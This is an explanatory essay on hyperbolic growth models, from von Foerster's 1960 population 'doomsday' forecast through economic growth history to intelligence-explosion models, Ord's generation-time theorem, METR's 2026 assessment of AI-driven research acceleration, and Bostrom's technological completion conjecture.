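If r is 1, the percentage growth rate is always k and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the percentage rises as A does. Growing by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/(k·A^r). Adding up these times from the starting value A₀ to infinity gives

t* = 1/(k(r − 1)A₀^(r−1)).

The total is finite because each further stretch of growth takes so much less time than the one before. If A₀ is 1, k is 0.02 and r is 2, then A = 1/(1 − 0.02t):

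| Year | Exponential growth at 2% | Hyperbolic growth | Hyperbolic growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 | 4% |
| 45 | 2.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 49 | 2.7 | 50 | 100% |
| 50 | 2.7 | infinite | infinite |

The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. For the first couple of decades, though, someone with rough data could hardly tell the two curves apart.

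The time left before the value becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of (r − 1) and the current growth rate. An r only slightly above 1 still gives a date, but a distant one. With r at 1.1 and growth at 2 percent a year, it is 500 years away.

Such a date is a mathematical singularity, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The model has to stop fitting before t*, although it may describe growth well for a long time until then. Ord also shows that a rising growth rate doesn't guarantee a singularity. If dA/dt = A·log A, A eventually overtakes every exponential but remains finite at every date.

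### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied this mathematics to world population. They worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply more slowly as they become crowded, because they compete for food. People can communicate and form coalitions, so the three researchers supposed that a larger human population might protect and feed itself better, and therefore grow faster. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and their best fit was

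N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, which is the middle of November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years.

The choice of Friday the 13th was probably a joke, since the date was also von Foerster's 115th birthday. According to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, Time magazine reported soon after publication that von Foerster wanted to draw attention to what unchecked growth would do, and did not expect an infinite population. The paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would keep the average family to a little over two children.

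The table compares the formula with estimates of the actual population. The estimates up to 1990 come from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1500 | 360 million | 425 million |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
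| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |

In 1962 Harold Dorn predicted in *Science* that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). For three decades, however, population stayed above the formula's predictions. Stuart Umpleby's list, *Papers on World Population*, includes his 1987 *Science* article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Population began to fall behind the formula around 1993, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). On the predicted day, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

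The failure would have been visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula requires a rate of 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which is 1.5 percent in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 14 percent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3 percent in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and was 1.8 percent in the 1980s, according to Kremer's figures. By the mid-1970s population was growing more slowly than the formula required, and the total stayed above the curve for almost twenty more years only because it had grown faster than required before then.

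The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) that "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The demographer Dean Spears explains there that population had grown mainly because fewer children died, and child mortality can fall from high to low only once. When most children survive, parents tend to have fewer of them. Contraception, city life, and education and paid work for women lowered birth rates further. In the Tiroler Tageszeitung article, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says people turned out to have a peoplo-stat already, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children.

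Biology would have kept population from following the curve to the end anyway. Under the formula, population always doubles in about half the time left before it becomes infinite, so by the spring of 2025 it would have had to double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy.

The economist Javier Birchenall revisited the forecast in *Science* in October 2026. In passages that appear in Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), he says the hyperbola was more accurate than the conventional projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. He thinks the forecast was flawed because it treated a temporary pattern as a universal law. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Birchenall replies that someone in 200 BC who extended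 the trends of the Neolithic period would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

Birchenall mocks the opposite fear too. He applies Japan's natural population decline of 0.77 percent a year to the whole world and announces that the planet will be empty on 5 May 3108. (A constant decline at that rate would still leave about two million people, but he did not mean the date seriously.)

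Population growth stopped accelerating without famine and long before people ran out of room. A feedback loop can therefore stop well short of any physical limit if people change how they respond.

### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster and colleagues said little about how coalitions would raise the growth rate. Kremer proposed a more definite mechanism. An idea takes the same effort to invent whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If everybody has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast. Kremer combined this with Thomas Malthus's assumption that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence level. Better technology then increases the population rather than income per person, and the additional people have more ideas.

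In Kremer's simplest model, output is A·p^α, where A is technology and p is population. The exponent α is below 1 because each additional worker on a fixed amount of land adds less than the last. Technology grows at the percentage rate g·p, where g is the inventiveness of one person. If income per person stays constant, population must grow at the rate

g·p/(1 − α).

The growth rate is proportional to population, which is the case r = 2.

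Kremer's figures fit this well for the modern period. World population was 720 million in 1750 and grew by 0.45 percent a year over the next fifty years. In 1960 it was 4.2 times as large, and its annual growth rate over the next decade was 4.5 times as high. The fit is worse for earlier periods. Between 1000 BC and AD 1, population grew by about 0.12 percent a year. In the following thousand years it grew by only 0.04 percent a year, although the population at the start was more than three times as large.

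A fuller version of Kremer's model allows for the slowdown in population growth after the 1960s, which the doomsday formula does not. If population takes time to catch up with technology, faster invention makes people richer for a while. If richer people have fewer children, population growth must eventually fall. The failure of the 1960 forecast is therefore evidence against the assumption that higher incomes lead to more children, but not against the idea that more people produce more inventions.

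Kremer tested the second link on regions that lost contact with one another. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from the Old World of Europe, Asia and Africa. People everywhere presumably started with similar techniques, but the larger regions had room for more people. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 5 people per square kilometre. The Americas came second with about 0.4, and Australia had about 0.03.

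The model predicts this order, but a handful of regions is too few to show that the model is right. Eurasia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which would have given it a lead even if population size had no effect on invention. Estimates of the population of the Americas before Columbus range from under 10 million to more than 100 million, and Kremer's density assumes about 14 million. The ranking would probably be the same with a much higher figure. Tasmania is a doubtful case, because archaeologists disagree about why its people gave up some of their tools.

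### One curve or several eras

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) modeled world output as a series of eras of exponential growth instead of a single accelerating curve. By his estimates, output took more than 200,000 years to double in the hunting and gathering era and about 900 years in the farming era. The industrial economy now doubles about every twenty years.

World growth can speed up in this way without any feedback. If one region produces 2 percent of world output and grows by 3 percent a year, while everywhere else grows by 0.1 percent, world growth is 0.16 percent at first, about 0.9 percent after a century and 2.6 percent after two. It rises because the fast region makes up a growing share of world output, even though neither part's growth rate changes. World growth will therefore level off at 3 percent, whereas under a hyperbola it would keep rising.

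AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* points out that even with Hanson's eras, growth could still continue at its usual rate for some time and then enter a much faster era. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier transitions to a new era in which output would double within days or weeks. But there have been only two such transitions, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, which is very little evidence about the size of a third.

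In Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman kept the single curve but added chance to it. In his model, random shocks such as a plague or a run of good harvests change the level of output and so affect all later growth. The model gives a range of dates instead of one, with a median near the middle of this century. In a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Roodman puts r at about 1.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives a similar estimate, 1.5 to 1.75.

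The world economy is growing too slowly to reach an infinite value near 2050. It has recently grown by about 3 percent a year. At that rate, with r at 1.55, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 60 years, which would put the date in the 2080s. A date near 2050 would require current growth of about 7.6 percent a year, roughly two and a half times as fast. World output grew faster in the 1960s than it does now, although the economy is several times larger today.

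Roodman also checked whether the industrial revolution could have been random variation around a smooth growth curve. He fitted the model to data up to 1700 and found that it gave output only about a one-in-ten chance of being as high as it was in 1820. One such result is not decisive, but it led him to accept that growth may speed up in episodes.

Ben Garfinkel's post examines the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, his name for the claim that the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. His main objections are that estimates for the ancient world are too poor to show whether growth was gradually accelerating before the industrial revolution, and that the only increase in the growth rate that is clear in the data, the industrial revolution itself, could be a single break with its own causes. He favours the view that growth in each earlier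 era followed no simple pattern but stayed below some rough upper limit. He suspects that climate and human evolution explain most of the changes in population before farming.

The objection about data is stronger because the studies share sources. Kremer took most of his early population figures from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. DeLong (1998) estimated ancient output from Kremer's series, using a relation between income and population growth that held from about 1850 to 1950. Hanson then used DeLong's output series. Angus Maddison's rival estimates also draw heavily on McEvedy and Jones for every date before 1500, according to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023). Kremer's and Hanson's findings that growth has accelerated are therefore not independent, and any curve fitted to DeLong's ancient output partly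 reflects his assumption that the same relation held in ancient times.

Roodman replies that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate was proportional to output, but a singularity requires only that the rate rose with output, so any r above 1 gives a date for one. The mathematics is correct, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence for a smooth curve. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko refitted world population with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He found that it first grew exponentially, doubling about every 2,000 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. The hyperbolic curve fits only from 1700 until the 1960s, less than three centuries, and Garfinkel could explain most of that growth as a single break at industrialization.

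Holden Karnofsky, who has relied on accelerating growth in arguments about the importance of this century, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That seems fair. Even bad data can show that growth is far faster now than it was in antiquity, but not whether one continuing process caused the increase.

Those who still take explosive growth seriously argue that growth has slowed since the 1960s because richer societies stopped turning extra output into more people, and therefore more researchers. They think AI systems that do research could restore that link. A later report for Open Philanthropy finds a plausible economic case that sufficiently advanced AI would cause explosive growth. The historical record is weak evidence either way, because until now nobody could increase the number of researchers by building them.

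## Machines that design better machines

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that he and John von Neumann had discussed how accelerating progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. His account does not mention thinking machines. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it would more likely than not be built in the 20th century.

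Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" in a 1983 magazine article and a 1993 essay. In the essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He was most interested in what people could know about it. A novelist can't write a convincing character far more intelligent than any human, and Vinge thought forecasters would have the same trouble describing a world run by such minds.

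People therefore use "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, for a limit on prediction and, following Ray Kurzweil, for the continuation of a long trend of accelerating change. In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that these ideas conflict. Kurzweil extends his curves well past the point where machines overtake people, but on Vinge's view no one can forecast beyond that point. Kurzweil also expects a smooth curve, whereas Good expected a sudden upswing. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity". But he described the change as a single exponential curve without a decisive tipping point, so someone could agree with him and still doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion.

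### Chalmers's argument and Thorstad's objections

Good moved quickly from a machine that designs a better machine to one that leaves human intelligence far behind. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the steps in between. He used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is roughly:

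1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ within centuries.

Each step assumes that nothing, such as a disaster or a decision to stop, gets in the way. Chalmers thought a lack of will, among people or machines, was a more likely obstacle than a lack of ability.

He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a kind of machine, which engineers should eventually be able to emulate. The second premise depends on how people build AI. Having children reliably produces human intelligence, but parents can't adjust the procedure to get superhuman children. If engineers reach human-level AI with a method they can extend, for example by training a larger system for longer, they can probably go beyond human level.

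The third premise is the most controversial. Chalmers supported it with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before, the 25th is more than ten times as intelligent as the original. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off at about 21 percent above the starting point.

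As evidence for proportionality, Chalmers observed that Alan Turing was far better than the average person at designing computers, although the difference in intelligence was more modest. But this comparison is between people who face the same problems. It is weak evidence about whether the tenth generation of machines could keep improving at the same rate, because that generation would face the problems that the first nine had left unsolved.

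The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on this in his reply, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that intelligence would have to keep growing rapidly over many generations, and that because very few processes do this, predicting it requires strong evidence. He expects ideas to become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips. He also expects physical limits on energy and chip size, and bottlenecks, since speeding up most parts of a process achieves little if one part stays slow.

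Thorstad also objects that performance rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess and weather forecasting, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce steady improvement. But whether improvement looks steady depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord notes that chess ratings are logarithms of playing strength. Each gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating points is exponential growth in odds. Thorstad's objection therefore requires an agreed scale for intelligence, which nobody has, but so does the claim that one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another.

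Thorstad is right that Chalmers gave little reason to expect sustained growth. But Thorstad's evidence doesn't rule it out, because falling research productivity matters less if the number of researchers rises quickly enough. We need a model that includes both effects to see which is larger.

### Solomonoff's four years

In a simple model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, computing speed doubles every two years while humans do the research, and then AI systems take over. When speed doubles, the AI researchers also think twice as fast, so they need only one year for the next doubling and half a year for the one after that.

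| Doublings completed | Time elapsed | Speed | Time for next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 1 year |
| 2 | 3 years | 4 | 6 months |
| 3 | 3.5 years | 8 | 3 months |
| 10 | 4 years less 34 hours | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 20 | 4 years less 2 minutes | about 1 million | 1 minute |

If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so infinitely many doublings would be complete by the end of the fourth year.

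Solomonoff's model assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research. According to Bloom and colleagues, the research effort behind chips has doubled about every ten years, while chip density has doubled about five times per decade. Each doubling of density therefore took roughly 15 percent more work than the last. With this correction, each doubling in the model takes 57 percent as long as the one before instead of 50 percent, and the time to the singularity rises from 4 years to about 4.7. Rising difficulty would prevent the singularity in this model only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last.

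The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to grow exponentially for the total time to be finite. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and so on, the total is 2 × (1 + ¼ + ⅑ + …), or about 3.3 years. If the second generation is only 2 times as fast as the first, the third 3 times and so on, the total grows without limit, though the first million generations would take about 29 years.

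### AI labour and harder ideas

Recent economic models apply the same reasoning to software. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, this is the case in which AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI, while the number of chips stays about the same. The usual equation is

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β).

A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the computing power available, C, multiplied by the software's efficiency, so L = C·A. Then

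dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β).

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth with r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is explosive only if λ exceeds β. Doubling A doubles the labour, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, but it also makes the next doubling 2^β times as hard. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

A September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, gives central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the first nine take about 17 months in total, and all the rest would follow within another two months.

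The working paper's λ is higher than many economists would accept. Ord's version of the model caps it at 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. But whether growth is explosive depends only on whether λ/β exceeds 1, and that ratio is easier to estimate. If software efficiency and research labour have both grown at constant rates, λ/β is the first rate divided by the second. For example, if efficiency doubled every year and labour every 18 months, λ/β would be 1.5.

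Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed such evidence in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden then put the ratio at between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They estimated a 60 percent chance that fully automated research would fit more than three years of AI progress into one, and a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Li and colleagues cite another estimate, with a 90 percent range of 0.73 to 2.09, and calculate that a distribution matching it gives a 74 percent chance of a ratio above 1. Both ranges are too wide to settle the matter because they include values below 1, at which the loop fizzles out.

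Software is also only part of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens this technological feedback and adds an economic one, because higher output pays for more research. A software feedback loop too weak to cause explosive growth by itself could therefore do so when combined with better chips and more money, although factories would probably slow that growth.

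The main objection is that AI researchers need experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need scarce computing power. Suppose labour provides a share s of what research needs and experiments provide the rest. If the supply of experiments is fixed, growth is explosive only if s·λ exceeds β. With the estimates from Chan's working paper, labour's share would have to be more than 72 percent. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, explosive growth is even less likely, because a large number of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for results.

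Davidson and others reply that more efficient software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If the number of experiments grows in proportion to A, the original condition λ > β applies again. This works if researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they must test ideas on models near the size of the largest, and these keep growing, efficiency gains won't let them run many more tests. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu examined data from four AI companies and found that labour substituted well for computing power in their basic model, but poorly once they allowed for the growing size of leading models.

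### Ord's theorem about generation time

Ord asks what else could prevent a singularity even if the returns to research are high. He starts with the general equation dA/dt = f(A), in which the speed of improvement may depend on capability in any way. The time A takes to reach infinity from a starting value A₀ is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity.

If f(A) is always positive, there is a singularity when this integral is finite. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Growth can be faster than exponential without meeting this condition, as with the equation dA/dt = A·log A. Research might follow that equation if A researchers learned a little from one another, making each one's productivity proportional to log A. In suitable units of time, A would rise from 10 to about 520 after one unit and 25 million after two.

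Such cases are rare among smooth equations like this one, but Ord argues that they become normal once we account for the fact that improvement comes in rounds. Before a successor can contribute, an AI system has to design it, and someone or something has to train and deploy it. He calls the length of one round the generation time.

If A grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², starting from 1, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If it instead grows in rounds that each last one unit and add A² to A, its values begin 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is extraordinarily fast, but A is still finite after any finite number of rounds, so there is no singularity if every round takes at least a day, or even a second.

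Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. Ord proves that A has a singularity if and only if

ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

Both conditions are necessary. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never passes a certain fixed level, however many rounds there are. Together the conditions are sufficient, because infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before then.

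Under the theorem, whether a singularity occurs depends surprisingly little on the size of each gain. Suppose the rounds take times 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, and each one multiplies A by 2^A. There is no singularity, because the total time is infinite. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01, the rounds shorten only slightly faster, but their total time is finite, and a gain of only 1/n per round is enough for a singularity. Solomonoff's model has a singularity because each round is half as long as the one before, not because speed doubles.

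Real rounds of improvement vary widely in length. Ord's examples are decades for a new way of printing chips, months for a better method of training a large model, and seconds for rewriting the software tools around a finished model. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements unless the slower rounds also advance. It is hard to see how a company could keep shortening the slower rounds toward zero.

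Li and colleagues found the same effect in a model where software contributes to research only after a fixed delay. Any delay prevents the singularity, but growth can still be fast. With a three-month delay and the estimates above, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, software 100 times as efficient as today's would be 10,000 times as efficient as today's after one doubling period and 100 million times as efficient after two.

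Ord thinks a likely course is that growth speeds up while AI shortens each round of improvement, continues at a faster exponential rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and slows as the technology approaches its limits. He warns that this could still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would bring a decade of progress.

Ord's results also imply that an explosion would be hard to recognise. Monthly growth that rises from 10 to 20 to 30 percent could continue in that pattern forever without reaching a singularity, though it might look like the approach to one. Some measures of capability may even become infinite without much happening. A machine that makes no errors has an infinite average time between errors, but it may only be doing a limited set of tasks perfectly. Because generation time strongly affects how an explosion would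 unfold, Ord suggests that leading AI companies should report theirs. He warns, though, that rough measurements would reveal little if the trend were close to the threshold.

### How early anyone could detect an explosion

Li and colleagues made the feedback loop random in order to find out how much warning it might give. Improvements arrive at unpredictable times, each multiplies capability by the same amount, and they become more frequent as capability rises. An observer watches them arrive and has to decide whether progress is accelerating or steadily exponential, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The conditions favour the observer, who sees every improvement and knows both the initial rate and how much it would rise if there were an explosion. With the estimates above, the results are:

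| Gain from each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months before decision | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Many small improvements provide enough data to detect the acceleration early, but if progress comes in a few large jumps, random gaps between them can hide it until most of the time before the explosion has passed. Large jumps also make the date of the explosion less certain. With gains of 1 percent, the middle 90 percent of dates fall between 15.5 and 17.9 months from the start, while with doublings they range from 9.7 to 31.9 months.

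Waiting for better information doesn't solve this problem, because in the model the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. Suppose each improvement is a doubling and a government needs twelve months to put a response in place. To have a 95 percent chance of finishing in time, it would have to begin while the expected wait for the next doubling was at least 5.6 months. In the model that wait is only 4.5 months at the start, so even a government that began immediately would have less than a 95 percent chance.

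The dates are not forecasts, because nobody knows how large a typical improvement is or whether the loop is explosive at all. Real observers don't know the true rate of improvement, as the model's ideal observer does, but they can interview researchers and examine how a company works, which the model leaves out.

### Evidence from inside the AI companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 assessing how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. The main measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark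 scores had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Staff still used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that AI's fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

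The size of the acceleration is less certain than the confidence interval suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports that METR also acknowledges that its index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Both would exaggerate the acceleration.

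Outsiders can't fully check the analysis because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

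Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure. In informal polls, those who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, AI agents in the company's research organisation were working a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been smaller than the humans'. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

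The figure of 3.1 measures hours rather than results, so we can't read it as a quadrupling of the research staff. Agents did very little high-level planning. Over the preceding six months, humans had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown considerably. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research companies automate or whether safety research keeps pace.

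The two companies' evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up research with people still in charge, but it doesn't establish that the loop is explosive. AI could double the speed of research once, as a better tool, without each further improvement arriving sooner than the last. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and changed its view several times during the investigation.

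### Forecasts of automated research

METR's report led several forecasters to expect automated research much sooner, including the AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario *AI 2027*. In August, the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had shortened its forecasts only slightly. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, then gave only a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group uses this term for roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the best human researchers without any AI.

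By November all the forecasters in the group thought this would probably happen in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development substantially. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters estimated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Counting 80 percent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives about the same number. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup by November.

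They then used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Assuming that progress continued at its recent rate, they got July or September 2027, depending on whether they allowed for uncertainty in the model's parameters. Extrapolating from employees' reports of their own productivity, they got the middle of 2028. When they kept only the runs of their old model that matched the new speed-up, the median was February 2027.

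The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most rely on data from the same company over the same few months. The old model's forecast is also doubtful, because the model had just failed to predict the speed-up and the forecasters had not worked out why. But the straight-line forecast doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, so critics who reject the feedback loop still have to explain why recent progress would slow.

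In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thought some people were overreacting to the METR report, since the companies had already described a similar acceleration.

Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the argument by Barnett and colleagues that the future of AI is already fixed, expects much slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

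These forecasts concern different milestones. Companies could automate AI research years before anyone automated nursing or construction, so a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is compatible with full automation in 2040. The forecasters disagree more clearly about AI that surpasses human experts. Erdil's estimate of 20 percent is lower than the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent even though it covers an additional year, but Erdil counts only AI that results from an intelligence explosion. The end of 2027 will provide a good test of the November forecast unless there is a deliberate slowdown, which the forecasters assumed would not happen.

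## Whether technology has a final state

Models of an intelligence explosion give infinite values at a certain date, but they fail before then, so capability would have to level off somewhere. The highest level it could reach is technological maturity, the state of having nearly every capability that physical law allows. Unlike Teilhard's Omega Point, maturity is only a limit, and nothing draws history toward it.

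### Bostrom's completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that technology will eventually reach a final state in which people have obtained every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. He called this the technological completion conjecture. A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

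He reasons that neglecting a technology only delays it. A society may ignore a line of research for centuries, but better instruments and general understanding keep making the work easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. The Human Genome Project, for example, took 13 years to sequence most of one human genome, and a laboratory can now sequence one in about a day.

Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be too difficult to achieve with any amount of work, or people might never develop a feasible technology even though other research continued. He doubts that difficulty alone would make the conjecture false, because a long series of feasible steps can be completed given enough time. The exception would be an enormously complex system that fails if any part is wrong and that engineers can neither test in pieces nor improve by trial and error.

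EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a shorter version that omits the words "important basic" and so covers every capability that physics allows. That version is almost certainly false, because a protein made of 100 amino acids can have about 10¹³⁰ different sequences, and nobody could learn to make and use every one. Nobody has precisely defined "important" or "basic" in Bostrom's wording, though, so a defender can dismiss any missing capability as unimportant. The conjecture also gives no date, so the absence of a technology in any particular year can't refute it. Claims about particular devices are easier to check, because engineers can use simulations and known physics to study machines they can't yet build.

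The conjecture leaves open most of what people care about. Suppose vaccines against engineered viruses arrive a century before anyone can make the viruses in one history, and a century after in another. Both histories may end with the same capabilities if somebody survives to continue research. The conjecture also leaves open when that will happen, and whether one government, everyone or a population of machines will get there first. Bostrom adds that people who have a capability may not use it in any particular way, or at all.

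### Why steady growth must end

In Overcoming Bias' *Limits To Growth*, Robin Hanson argued that economic growth can't continue at familiar rates for another ten thousand years. If the world economy doubled every 15 years for that long, it would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰, but the galaxy contains only about 10⁷⁰ atoms.

Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, made the same argument with growth of 2 percent a year. After 8,200 years,

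1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

By his high estimate, the galaxy has about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, so each atom would have to support about six economies the size of today's. The number per reachable atom would be even higher, because the galaxy is roughly 100,000 light-years across and nobody could reach most of it in time.

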